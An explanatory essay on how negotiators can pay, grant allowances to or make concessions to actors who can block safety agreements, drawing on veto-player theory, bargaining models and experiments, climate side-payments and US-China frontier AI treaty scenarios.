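# Paying for consent: incentives for actors who can block a safety agreement

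## What it means to hold a veto over a safety agreement

Suppose ten towns share a river polluted by a solvent that makes people ill. Nine of them want a rule against discharging it, but the tenth, at the head of the valley, has the factory that discharges most of it. The nine can vote for any rule they like, but the river will stay almost as polluted if the tenth refuses to follow it.

Agreements on dangerous technology often depend on an actor in the tenth town's position, such as a government with the most advanced programme, a legislature that has to ratify the treaty, or a country that supplies a material nobody else can. The other parties can threaten that actor, carry on without it, or offer it something in return for its consent. States have made such offers in bargaining over ozone-depleting chemicals, greenhouse gases and nuclear weapons, and researchers now propose them for frontier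 AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The drawback is that once nine towns have paid the tenth to stop, one of the nine may consider starting so that it will be paid to stop too.

A veto holder is an actor whose refusal prevents others from adopting an agreement or stops it from working once adopted. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the idea to compare national governments. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) uses the term "veto player" for any person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. A new law in Greece needs approval only from parliament, while one in the United States needs approval from the House, the Senate and the President, unless two-thirds of both chambers override the President. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) divides these actors into institutional ones, which a constitution names,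 and partisan ones, the parties whose votes hold a governing coalition together.

Each veto player rules out every proposal it likes less than the status quo. Tsebelis calls the remaining outcomes, which could replace the status quo, its "winset". The winset shrinks as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move apart. He uses the winset to explain why President Clinton's ambitious healthcare plan failed but small changes were later possible.

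Counting veto players can mislead, though. Suppose the ninth town has a small factory of its own and wants a mild rule. It will prefer any rule that both the strictest towns and the tenth town prefer to the current situation, because its wishes lie between theirs. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed", meaning that its veto changes nothing. The actors to worry about in a negotiation are therefore those with the most extreme preferences.

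Tsebelis's theory does not cover the bargain that the nine towns have in mind. He assumes that no rational player accepts an outcome it likes less than the status quo, and in a footnote he excludes cases where someone rewards the player for accepting, for instance by promising it the decision on another issue. He does not deny that this happens, but he objects that side deals make almost any outcome acceptable and leave nothing to analyse systematically. That seems too pessimistic, because people who offer rewards have to give something up, which limits the deals they will make.

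### Formal and de facto vetoes

A formal veto is the power to block an agreement under written rules, such as a consensus requirement or a ratification vote. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, for example, any one of 128 states can block an agreement, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

The upstream town has no formal right to block an agreement, but its factory gives it a de facto veto. This kind of veto comes from capability, supply or the ability to disrupt. Tsebelis deliberately concentrates on institutions and parties, which every democracy has, and says little about influential ministers or army officers, who can block decisions in some countries but not others. That is a large omission for agreements on technology.

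The country with the leading developers of a technology can defeat a limit on it by continuing to develop it, because everyone else's restraint does not hold back the most advanced work. A dominant supplier can do damage in a different industry. China dominates rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for weapons, cars and consumer electronics. In October 2025 its government imposed sweeping export controls on them, as AFP's *Fentanyl, beans and Ukraine* (2025) reports.

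A state that can disrupt an agreement can hold a veto over it without having a lead or a monopoly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a country that was once far behind and remains outside an AI agreement. It acquires enough chips to train a system at the size the agreement permits, which puts it on roughly equal footing with the leading members, and begins to build a data centre. Developers have completed the fastest such building so far in about four months, so Finke recommends that members be free to withdraw at four months' notice. The country in this scenario gains its veto by acquiring chips, possibly years after the members signed.

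One country can hold both a formal and a de facto veto. American companies lead in AI, which gives the United States a de facto veto over limits on it, and the US Senate has a formal veto over any treaty the president signs. A formal veto usually loses its force after the vote, but a state with a de facto veto can still defeat the agreement a year later by continuing to do what it prohibits.

### Why the United States and China each have one over frontier AI

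Each country has a de facto veto over limits on AI because a limit that leaves it out would not last. No rule lets either country stop the rest of the world from adopting one.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They conclude that the United States and China are both essential to any deal and that its terms must accommodate both countries' strategic interests.

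*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause, describes how a country that is behind catches up when the leader halts. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, about a tenth in Gan's example. As the gap narrows, there is less left to pick up, so the follower slows. A follower that starts six months behind therefore needs 12 months to draw level. If its compute (the computing power, mainly specialised chips, used to train and run AI) matches the leader's, it needs only 4.4 months.

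Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from another group's scenario and fitted the model to them, so neither figure is a measurement of China. The model still shows why the leader's extra time is finite and why an American government would hesitate to accept a limit that China rejects. China's refusal can therefore keep the United States from adopting a limit before anyone tests it with China.

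The American veto is more direct, since a limit on frontier AI without the United States would exempt the companies at the frontier. After a summit in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and put its lead over China at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Finke assumes a lead of about seven months. The difference matters because a longer lead makes it safer for the United States to pause alone, which reduces China's leverage, but also gives an American president more to lose by pausing.

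A veto holder need not dislike the rule it blocks. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the American and Chinese governments would ideally stop altogether, but each worries that the other will keep racing. They address this by jointly restricting the size of new training runs and verifying each other's compliance.

Both sides would keep their vetoes even after signing an agreement. In Gan's model, compute keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the less time a country that secretly resumed work would need to reach the frozen frontier. In the model's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years. Once it drops below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation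 is worth to at least one side. That date depends on the assumed costs and payoffs, but catch-up time falls because compute grows.

Other countries also matter, but later. Scher and colleagues think that a pact between the two powers without global enforcement would fail when the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. They expect the two powers to have enough influence to bring in nearly every other country, but this diplomatic forecast could easily be wrong.

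So far the US and China have agreed on matters that do not restrict their AI race. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026. He said Trump and Xi accepted that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and stressed that the agreement had nothing to do with competition. Earlier the same week, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips.

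### Payments, allowances, concessions and the alternatives

An inducement is anything the other parties offer in return for consent. It can be a payment, an allowance or a concession. A payment is money, fuel, technology or access given to the veto holder. The nine towns might buy the tenth a treatment plant. An allowance is permission to do more of the restricted activity than others may, or than the rule would otherwise permit. The towns might let the upstream factory discharge 40 barrels of solvent a year while everyone else may discharge five. A concession is a change to the agreement's terms, or a compromise in some other dispute, made to win consent. The nine might remove surprise inspections from the text, or drop a lawsuit against the tenth town over a bridge.

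Different people bear the burden in each case. Taxpayers in the nine towns fund the treatment plant. The 40-barrel allowance harms the health of whoever drinks the water, so it wins consent by permitting some of the harm that the rule was meant to prevent. Giving up inspections costs nothing at first, and the towns may find out what they lost only when someone cheats. A negotiator short of money may therefore prefer allowances and concessions even when a payment would do less damage.

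The alternatives to inducement are threats, which announce a penalty for refusing, and sanctions, which impose one. Scher and colleagues propose combining inducements and sanctions for reluctant countries, first offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, then imposing economic sanctions if the offer fails. Threats are less straightforward against an actor that can retaliate. Trump answered China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 by announcing tariffs of 100 percent on all Chinese goods. AFP reported that before the tariffs took effect, the Chinese government suspended its controls for a year and the United States suspended some of its own export restrictions for the same period. Either the threat or the American concession may have moved Beijing, and the sequence of events does not show which.

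The other parties can also go ahead without the veto holder. Against a formal veto this can work very well:

- **Change the rule.** Until the mid-1980s European Community governments made decisions in the Council of Ministers by unanimity, so each of them had a veto. The Single European Act, signed in 1987 in Tsebelis's account, introduced voting by qualified majority, and within five years the members had passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market.
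- **Use another procedure.** When the French president François Mitterrand refused to sign his opponents' government ordinances, the right-wing majority introduced the same measures as bills in parliament, where he had no veto.
- **Leave the forum.** States that wanted to ban cluster munitions concluded a treaty in 2008 outside the UN weapons convention and its consensus rule, a precedent that Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* recalls in its report on the autonomous weapons talks.

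Changing their voting rules or founding a new river association would not help the nine towns, because the solvent would still come downstream. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so going ahead without a veto holder works well when the others can do without its signature, but poorly when they need it to change its conduct.

### Outside option, baseline and holdout

How much the tenth town can ask for depends first on its outside option, which is what it expects to get without an agreement. If the factory earns the town three million a year and the rule would close it, the town will refuse an offer of two million. It might accept the same offer if the factory were about to shut anyway.

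With AI the outside option is harder to judge, because without an agreement the race continues and nobody knows who would win it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could both gain by promising in advance to share the benefits of superintelligence, since a guaranteed 20 percent of all power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20 percent chance of having everything. Suppose each side values a share at its square root, so that each additional percent matters less than the one before. A side with a 20 percent chance of winning would then accept any guaranteed share above 4 percent, and a side with an 80 percent chance would accept any share above 64 percent. Those minimums add up to 68 percent, so a deal is possible. But if both sides put their own chances at 80 percent, each wants at least 64 percent and no division will satisfy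 both. They would also need to agree before either side wins, because the winner would no longer have a reason to share.

A baseline is the conduct or quantity against which the other parties measure a veto holder's restraint when deciding how much to pay for it. Suppose the upstream factory discharged 100 barrels last year, plans to discharge 140 next year, and agrees to come down to 60. That is 40 barrels less than last year and 80 less than it planned. If the nine towns pay by the barrel, using the plan as the baseline doubles their bill without making the river any cleaner. This gives the factory's owners a reason to announce a large plan.

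Holdout means refusing or delaying consent in order to be paid more. The tenth town might be content with three million but insist on eight because it knows the other nine have already signed and cannot finish without it. Another town might ask for eight because closing the factory would cost it that much. Those downstream cannot tell the two towns apart. If they treat a genuine objection as a bluff, the agreement may collapse, but if they pay a bluffer in full, every other town learns how much it can demand.

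Any such bargain therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the inducement won consent, meaning that the veto holder did what it promised and would not have done so without it. The second is whether the inducement encouraged further blocking, either by the same actor or by others who saw what that actor gained by refusing.

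## What a veto holder's consent costs

The upstream town will want at least the three million a year its factory earns. If a clean river is worth ten million a year to the nine towns downstream, they will pay no more than that. Any sum in between leaves both sides better off than no agreement would.

Any payment for consent has a lower and an upper limit. The veto holder will accept no less than the value of its outside option minus what the agreement is worth to it before any payment. The payers will offer no more than what the agreement is worth to them minus the value of their own outside option. If the lower limit is above the upper one, no payment will produce an agreement.

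### A price for joining an AI agreement

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model two rival powers that can either race for dominance in AI or keep to an agreement that preserves the balance between them. The agreement is worth 1 to each power. U(W) is the value of winning the race, so a U(W) of 1.5 means that a power values dominance half as much again as the agreement. P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in disaster for both, such as a war or the loss of control over AI systems. P(win) is a power's chance of coming out ahead if there is no disaster. Losing counts as zero, and so does disaster. Racing is therefore worth

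U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(win)

and a power prefers the agreement when this comes to less than 1.

Aarne and Petrie use 1.5 for U(W) and 0.1 for P(doom) as examples. They reason that a government that valued territory and resources in simple proportion might put U(W) anywhere from 2 to 10, while one that cared about little beyond keeping what it has would put it near 1. For P(doom), the risk of disaster, they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They go higher because that figure allowed for the possibility that countries would coordinate, and probably left out lesser disasters such as a great-power war. Both values are guesses, so any estimate of the incentive needed to win consent that relies on them is also a guess.

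With these inputs, a power gains by breaking the agreement only if its chance of winning is above 74 percent. The same calculation applies to joining, except that one power may already be far ahead. If the leader has an 80 percent chance, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader and 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 to the laggard, so the leader turns down an equal agreement worth 1. Aarne and Petrie are correct that a power with an 80 percent chance might still join, given plausible values, but it would not join under their own example values.

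They add that the laggard could offer concessions to bring the leader in, but they don't calculate how large these would be. That calculation requires the further assumption that value can move from one side to the other without loss. The leader then needs at least 0.08 to join, and the laggard can give up to 0.73 without being worse off than in the race. The two powers together get 2 from the agreement and 1.35 from racing, a gain of 0.65. If they split that gain equally, the laggard gives the leader about 0.41, five times the leader's minimum. This equal-split transfer is always half the difference between the two outside options.

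With U(W) at 1.5 and the leader's chance at 80 percent, the price varies with the risk of disaster:

| P(doom) | Least the leader will accept | Most the laggard will pay | Payment that splits the gain equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | nothing | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | nothing | 0.79 | 0.32 |

At a P(doom) of 0.2 racing is worth only 0.96 to the leader, which would join unpaid. The switch comes at one in six. Above one in three, even a power certain of winning would prefer the agreement. (Aarne and Petrie give that last threshold as 1/U(W), or about 67 percent, but their formula yields 1 − 1/U(W).)

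A leader that would join for nothing can still ask for payment. Evidence of danger lowers the minimum the leader would accept, but it also makes the laggard fear the race more and so raises the most it would pay. Such evidence therefore makes a deal easier to reach, but not much cheaper unless the laggard can tell how worried the leader is.

The value of winning, U(W), matters more than the risk, P(doom). With P(doom) at 0.1 and U(W) at 2, the leader needs 0.44 and the laggard can pay up to 0.64. If U(W) rises above about 2.2, the race is worth more to the two powers together than the agreement, and no payment between them can make both prefer the agreement. U(W) would be that high if the winner expected to take a great deal from third countries, or to gain wealth that the agreement would rule out.

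If both sides agree on the size of the lead, it changes only who pays whom. If they disagree, there may be no payment both will accept. For example, if the leader puts its chance at 80 percent and the laggard puts its own at 70, the laggard will pay no more than 0.055, but the leader still wants 0.08.

Two simplifications make consent look easier to buy than it probably is. The first is scoring defeat as zero, the same as extinction, though Aarne and Petrie concede that states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. If losing is worth 0.3, the leader needs at least 0.13 and the laggard will give up at most 0.51. The second is assuming that transfers lose no value. A concession that lowers the laggard's payoff by 0.2 may raise the leader's by only 0.1. Some inducements also change the race. If the laggard handed over chips that raised the leader's chance of winning from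 80 to 85 percent, racing would become worth 1.15 to the leader, and the minimum it would accept would nearly double.

### When the payers can replace one another

An equal split is only a convention. A veto holder can do much better if it needs some partner but does not care which.

In a game with three players, A, B and C, any group that contains A and at least one other player can make an agreement worth 1, while B and C can achieve nothing without A. If they settle on 0.8 for A and 0.1 each for B and C, A can do better by dropping C, offering B 0.15 and keeping 0.85. C would rather have 0.05 than nothing, so it offers to take B's place for that share. B then lowers its own demand, and the two keep undercutting each other until their shares reach zero.

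Game theorists call a division stable, or "in the core", if no group can do better by leaving and making its own arrangement. A and B must receive at least 1 between them, since they could get that much without C. Only 1 is available, so C gets nothing. B also gets nothing by the same argument, applied to A and C, so the only stable division gives everything to A.

The result changes if B and C also hold vetoes. No pair can then get anything on its own, and every division that gives all three at least their outside options is stable. A's large share in the earlier case came as much from competition between B and C as from its own veto. If A and B are both essential and C is replaceable, C still gets nothing, but any division between A and B is stable. This last case is closest to the one Scher and colleagues describe for AI, in which the United States and China are both indispensable. The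 core then doesn't determine how those two divide the gains, though it implies that countries whose participation is useful but replaceable can expect little in return.

*Voting And Vetoing* (Winter, 1994) reaches the same conclusion by modelling the offers and votes in a committee: members without a veto earn nothing in every equilibrium. It also studies setting a deadline and adding more members without a veto as ways to weaken the veto. *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari, 2021) summarises a later version of Winter's model, in which members without a veto keep a share when delay causes losses, but that share shrinks towards zero as those losses become small. A veto holder that loses little by waiting can therefore demand more for its consent.

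Nunnari studied committees that repeatedly bargain over the same budget, keeping the last division until a new one passes. A proposal needs the votes of the veto player and one other member. Suppose the budget is 60 tokens, the veto player and one member have 30 each, and the third has nothing. The veto player can turn to the third member, who will accept the fewest tokens for a vote. That member still wants some tokens, because the veto player can block any later attempt to take back what it gains now. Nunnari calculated that the third member would demand δ/(3 − 2δ) times the richer non-veto member's share, where δ measures how much the members care about the next round.

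With δ at 0.75, the demand is half the richer member's share, or 15 tokens, and the veto player's share rises to 45. At its next turn to propose, the veto player can make the same kind of deal with the member that just lost its share, and reach 52.5. It never accepts a cut from such a position, so its share only rises. Patience among the other members slows this process but does not stop it in the equilibrium that Nunnari describes. Removing the veto player's right to propose does stop it, because the other two then have no reason to offer the veto player more than it already holds.

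### What people do with a veto in the laboratory

Real veto holders take a large share, but less than these models predict. In *Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010), three-person committees, some with a veto player, divided a sum of money. The dissertation *Essays on veto bargaining games* (2007) describes a version of the experiment in which the sum shrank after every rejected proposal, by half in committees where agreement was urgent and by 5 percent in the others.

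The survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020) reports that veto players who made the proposal kept significantly more than other proposers, including proposers in committees without a veto. They still got less than theory predicts. Their partners nearly always wanted more than the equilibrium offer, although Kagel and colleagues found that members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than members with one. In an additional treatment that separated the right to block from the right to propose, the right to block was worth more.

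These committees also took longer to agree, especially when waiting cost little, although in theory every committee should have settled at once. Most of the extra delay arose when an ordinary member made the first proposal and could not get it passed. Through this delay, the veto also cost the committees money that nobody received.

In Nunnari's experiment, the division could change from round to round. He recruited 96 students at the University of California San Diego, who worked in committees of three to split 60 tokens, worth two dollars, in each round. A computer drew the starting division at random. Each member then proposed a division, and the computer picked one of the proposals. It passed if the veto player and at least one other member preferred it to the current division. A die roll then determined whether the game continued, with a probability of three-quarters in "patient" committees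 and one-half in "impatient" ones.

The veto player's share rose over the rounds, and it rose faster in impatient committees, as Nunnari had predicted. Across all rounds, the veto player held at least two-thirds of the budget 36 percent of the time in patient committees and 43 percent in impatient ones. Once a veto player had that much, the committee kept the share at that level in at least 97 percent of rounds.

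Fair divisions lasted longer than Nunnari's theory predicted. The theory implied that a committee would abandon a split that gave everyone at least a quarter as soon as anyone made a proposal. Such splits survived 80 percent of rounds in patient committees and 55 percent in impatient ones. The games averaged about four rounds in one treatment and two in the other, which is too short for convergence on the veto player and may explain part of the gap between theory and results. But short games cannot explain why members kept a fair split that they were expected to drop immediately.

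Sethi and Verriest (2025), in *Endogenous Limits on Veto Power in Dynamic Bargaining*, offer an explanation for why a veto player cannot always take the full surplus, and say that it fits the existing experimental data better than earlier models. Ordinary members who are patient and start with large shares protect each other. Each refuses to help strip the other of its share, knowing it would be next. In their model, keeping the veto player away from the drafting is not a reliable remedy, because giving the other two members more control over proposals can break their cooperation. The veto player therefore sometimes gains by handing that control over.

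In another laboratory experiment, described in the 2020 survey, Christiansen and colleagues had three-member committees choose a common policy, with or without a separate budget to distribute among themselves. First proposals passed much more often when money was available, and the members were generally better off in total. The chosen policy also moved away from the middle member's preference, towards one of the extremes.

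The experiments had students bargaining over two dollars, so they are weak evidence of what a government would demand for its security. They are better evidence of whether the models' logic holds. Participants with a veto did use it to collect more over time, and the others kept a share mainly when they refused to be turned against each other.

### When only the veto holder knows its own price

Everyone in these experiments could see how much money was at stake, but the nine towns cannot see the factory's accounts, and an American president cannot observe how much China's leaders fear an uncontrolled race.

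In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, because of this ignorance, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every mutually beneficial deal without an outside subsidy. Their result applies to one buyer and one seller who each know only their own valuation and can't be sure that a deal is possible. In their standard example, the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. Under the best possible procedure, they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25, so seven out of 16 worthwhile deals fail. The buyer understates its value and the seller overstates its cost to get a better price, and when the true gain is small, these misstatements leave no price that both will accept.

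George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that if every participant can refuse, the chance of agreement falls towards zero as the group gets larger, even when all of them know that the project is worth more than it costs.

Suppose each of ten veto holders would lose either one million or five million from a rule, with equal probability. The payers gain four million per veto holder, and the average loss is three million, so the rule is worth having. An offer of four million each will satisfy only those who lose one million, and the chance that all ten do is less than one in a thousand. An offer of five million each would satisfy everybody, but it costs more than the rule is worth to the payers. Asking the veto holders what they would lose does not help, because in a large group one answer hardly affects whether the deal goes ahead, so each of them answers five million.

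The difficulty is smaller when most participants would sign without being paid. The towns don't have to negotiate a payment with a member that likes the rule, and the veto players Tsebelis calls "absorbed" add nothing to the total they must pay. The difficulty is greatest when many members have something real to lose and only they know how much.

The right to refuse can make a coalition smaller, even when few players are involved. *Veto power and coalition formation in the commons* describes an experiment in which five players drew on a shared resource and could form groups to manage it. All five formed a single group more often when one player, chosen at random, could impose membership than when the players could decline and make counter-proposals.

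Private information also makes it worthwhile to risk a breakdown in talks. Hwang (2024), in *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference*, explains brinkmanship this way, using a model of repeated bargaining in which one or both sides hold private information. A veto holder that really would lose five million can show it by letting talks fail, because a bluffer would lose more from the failure. The payers learn the true price, but only after losing time or the agreement itself.

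### Paying members to stay

A country paid to close a factory can reopen it a month later, so the price of lasting consent depends partly on when the payers hand over the money. *Financial Transfers and Climate Cooperation* (Kerr, Lippert and Lou, 2019) examines this timing for climate agreements. In its model, members gain enough from low emissions to cooperate without payment, but applicants gain too little and will join only if the members pay them. In every period, countries first invest in green technology and then choose how much to emit. If any country cheats, they all return permanently to business as usual.

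Kerr and colleagues compare paying an applicant at the start, after it has invested, and after the members have observed its emissions. Paying last is cheapest when it works. An applicant that cheats loses the current payment as well as future ones, so a smaller sum is enough to deter cheating.

Heavy investment in green technology makes clean production cheaper, which lowers the transfer an applicant needs, but an applicant may prefer to skip the investment and cheat later. Small countries with little green technology, high investment costs and large cuts to make are the most likely to do this. Members may have to pay these countries once the investment is in place, and pay more in total.

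Late payment tempts the members too, since they can keep the money once the applicant has done its part. Kerr and colleagues therefore add a trusted third party, which collects the funds in advance and releases them if emissions stay low. The applicant accepts the smaller sum it would take if paid on results, and the members will pay as much as they would at the start. This makes cooperation possible in the widest range of cases and at the lowest price. It works only if someone can measure the conduct the members are paying for and both sides trust whoever holds the money.

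A payment to one country can also affect the others. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of models in which countries join an agreement only if it serves them. Without additional incentives, typically two or three countries join, because each prefers to keep polluting while benefiting from the others' cuts. Larger agreements can form when countries differ, but in one such model the additional members had little to contribute.

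In Grabisch and colleagues' model, countries join or leave an agreement one at a time until none wants to move. Charging a country for leaving can produce a larger stable agreement. They point out that the charge can also represent the price of keeping that country in, when its presence encourages others to join. A penalty for leaving and a payment of the same size for staying might then keep the same members in, but the reluctant country would pay the penalty, while its partners would fund the payment. A country whose exit would lead others to leave can ask to be paid for preventing those exits as well as for staying in itself.

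### What a better fallback does to the price

Suppose the nine towns find that they could filter their own drinking water for four million a year. Even if they never build the filters, they will no longer pay the upstream town more than four million, because filtering would give them the same benefit. The factory still earns three million, so the price must now fall between three and four million, rather than between three and ten.

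In Aarne and Petrie's example, the laggard would pay up to 0.73 because its fallback is poor. If better defences made defeat worth 0.3 to the laggard and left the leader's prospects unchanged, the laggard's maximum payment would fall to 0.51 and the equal-split payment would fall from 0.41 to 0.30. Catching up has a larger effect because it also worsens the leader's alternative. With a 40 percent chance of winning, the laggard could expect 0.54 from the race and the leader only 0.81. The leader would then join without payment, and an equal split would pay the leader about 0.14.

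Pursuing that saving may be dangerous, because a laggard that catches up by cutting its safety work raises P(doom), which leaves both powers worse off if the talks fail. A fallback can also become good enough to prevent a deal. If racing is worth more than 0.92 to the laggard, the laggard will not give up even the 0.08 that the leader requires. Similarly, if filters cost only two million, the nine towns would buy them and the factory would go on discharging solvent.

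Payers who can replace one another can improve their position more cheaply by bargaining together. If B and C promise to accept only offers that include both of them, A faces a single counterpart, and an equal split gives A half the total instead of all of it. If the total is 1 and B and C can make a limited agreement worth 0.4 without A, including A adds 0.6, and A's half of that is 0.3. A's best reply is to offer B a little more in private, so the promise holds only as long as B believes that, if it accepted, it would lose its own share next.

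## How payment can encourage the threat it is meant to remove

Suppose that, after the nine towns have paid the tenth to close its solvent factory, a town on a tributary spends six million building one of its own. The new factory will earn half a million a year for ten years, a total loss of one million, so nobody would build it just to make solvent. Once it is built, though, closing it would cost the town five million in future earnings. The town asks for seven million to close it, and if the others agree, the town makes a profit of one million.

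The payment to the tenth town was compensation, because the rule took away income that the town would have kept earning from solvent. The payment to the tributary town is extortion, because that town would have built nothing if it had never expected a payment. To tell the two apart, the payers have to ask what each town would have done without that expectation.

The tributary town is extorting money because it took on the cost of its factory in order to be paid. Its threat is still credible. It has already spent the six million, so it will run the factory if the others refuse today, and closing would cost it real money. What the town would do after a refusal therefore doesn't show whether it is extorting money, and neither does the size of the payment. If the tenth town holds out for eight million a year to give up three, it is bargaining hard over a real loss. The tributary town would be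 extorting money even if it settled for slightly over six.

Many veto holders fall between the two towns, and nobody can observe what they would have done without the prospect of payment. The best evidence is how they behaved before anyone mentioned money, whether the activity covers its own costs, and what similar actors do when they can't expect a payment. A government that funded a weapons programme for 20 years without expecting a payment has a better claim to compensation than one that started its programme after a neighbour was paid.

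### Paying countries that stay outside

Compensation can undermine an agreement even when the recipients make no profit from it. *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement* (Hoel and Schneider, 1997) models a treaty whose members pay non-members to cut emissions. Each non-member receives only the cost of its cuts, minus what it gains from its own lower pollution. In the model, these payments still reduce the number of countries that want to join.

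The countries in this model have identical economies and suffer equally from pollution. Those outside the treaty also face other disadvantages, such as embarrassment or exclusion from trade agreements, which grow as more countries join. Without payments, a country that leaves avoids the expense of cutting its emissions but faces these disadvantages, and the remaining members pollute more in response. With payments, members must cut their own emissions and also jointly pay for every outsider's cuts. A country that leaves no longer contributes to those payments, and the remaining members compensate it for the cuts it still makes.

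In Hoel and Schneider's example with 100 countries, 54 join the treaty if there are no payments, but only three join if members pay outsiders to cut emissions. Suppose the best policy for the world would cut emissions by 60 percent, from 100 to 40. The treaty without payments cuts them to 82, and the treaty with payments only to 98. Each of the 54 members of the larger treaty cuts its emissions by 32 percent. The three members of the smaller treaty care only about the damage to themselves, so they pay each outsider to cut just 2.4 percent.

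The effect depends on the number of countries. With ten countries, nine join if there are no payments, but only six join if there are. With eight or fewer, all of them join either way. This problem is therefore less of a risk for an agreement that needs only two or three powers than for a climate treaty.

Hoel and Schneider assume that staying outside an agreement has the same drawbacks for a country whether or not there are payments. They note that an official payment scheme might make staying outside more respectable, which would reduce membership further. They also warn against basing policy on a single example in which countries decide only once.

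Other models lead to the opposite conclusion, under the assumption that the payers will cooperate whatever the others do. Finus (2004) reviews this work in *Modesty pays* and objects that the conclusion follows almost trivially from the assumption, and that such a commitment does not fit treaties that nobody can enforce.

Sælen's *Side-payments* provides a more useful counterexample. It simulates climate clubs that pay countries to join, using data on real countries' emissions, incomes and populations. One or two large emitters could start a club that grew to cover a substantial share of global emissions, if the worldwide benefits of cutting emissions were at least about three times the costs. The clubs grew larger when new members also helped to pay. Sælen attributes this success to the large differences between countries, which Hoel and Schneider mostly leave out. Payment also rewards different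 things in the two models, since Sælen's countries have to join before they are paid.

### A good held hostage

Payers may also have no reason to pay quickly. *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad, 2013) studies a seller who owns something that a buyer only wants left alone. The main example is a tropical forest that the seller could profitably cut down. The buyer benefits from the forest for as long as it stands, whoever owns it.

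The buyer has no need to pay if the seller leaves the forest standing, but the seller has no reason to do so if the buyer never pays. If the seller were certain of being paid next year, it would wait, and the buyer could then put off paying again.

In each period of the model, the buyer first decides whether to pay. If it doesn't, the seller decides whether to act. The game ends once the buyer pays or the seller acts. Harstad focuses on strategies that stay the same from one period to the next. If the price is high enough to make waiting worthwhile for the seller, both sides have to randomize. The buyer pays with a probability that leaves the seller indifferent between acting and waiting, and the seller acts with a probability that leaves the buyer indifferent between paying and waiting.

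Suppose the buyer would lose E = 10 if the seller acted, the seller would gain C = 2 from acting, and the price of restraint is P = 5. Both sides value a payoff in the next period at δ = 0.9 of its worth today, and the buyer has no cost of guarding the forest after buying it. Harstad's formulas then give:

- chance that the buyer pays in a given period = C/(P − C) × (1 − δ)/δ = 7.4 percent
- chance that the seller acts if unpaid = (1 − δ)P/(E − δP) = 9.1 percent

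We can check the first figure by working out what a seller gets by waiting. It has a 7.4 percent chance of receiving 5 next period, and otherwise faces the same choice again, which is worth 2. Waiting is therefore worth an average of 2.22 next period, or 2 today, the same as acting now. A buyer that waits has a 9.1 percent chance of losing 10. Otherwise it can pay 5 next period, equivalent to paying 4.5 today. Its average loss is 5, the same as the price.

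The standoff lasts about six periods on average. In 53 percent of cases it ends with the seller carrying out the threat, although both sides would have preferred a sale. The buyer does no better than if it had paid at the start. The seller could have had 5 but can expect only 2.22.

The price makes a large difference to the outcome:

| Price | Buyer pays in a given period | Seller acts if unpaid | Chance that payment comes first |
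|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 4% | 87% |
| 5 | 7% | 9% | 47% |
| 8 | 4% | 29% | 12% |

A higher price doesn't help the seller, because the buyer then pays less often. The seller's expected payoff is 2.22 in every row, since it equals C/δ, the gain from acting divided by the discount factor.

The same expression shows why payment can encourage the threat. If the seller raises its gain from acting by 1, its expected payoff rises by 1.11, which is more than it would rise if nobody cared about the forest. Making the forest more valuable to the buyer, however, earns the seller nothing. If the seller's gain from acting is 3 instead of 2, the buyer has to pay in 17 percent of periods to keep the seller waiting. Harstad mentions that a seller can raise this gain by investing in roads and logging capacity, or by making deals that open markets for timber.

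Harstad gives an example of a seller that carried out the threat. Villagers in the Solomon Islands had agreed to protect bottlenose dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars from a conservation group. After receiving little of the money, they killed as many as 900 dolphins.

In another case, few donors offered to pay. *Does It Pay to Play?* (Bayer and Urpelainen, 2013) describes how Ecuador asked international donors for $3.6 billion to leave untouched the oil beneath Yasuní National Park, about a fifth of its reserves. In 2009, Germany and Spain promised to set aside $70 million between them, but the scheme needed $350 million a year. Ecuador's parliament approved drilling in October 2013.

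Bayer and Urpelainen attribute such failures to the bargain that donors expect. The more a donor would suffer from the damage, the weaker its position in the talks, and the less it gains by taking part. More donors join when the recipient would suffer too, or when donors get something that non-donors don't, such as export opportunities. Ecuador's request fits this account, though donors may also have doubted that a later Ecuadorian government would keep the promise.

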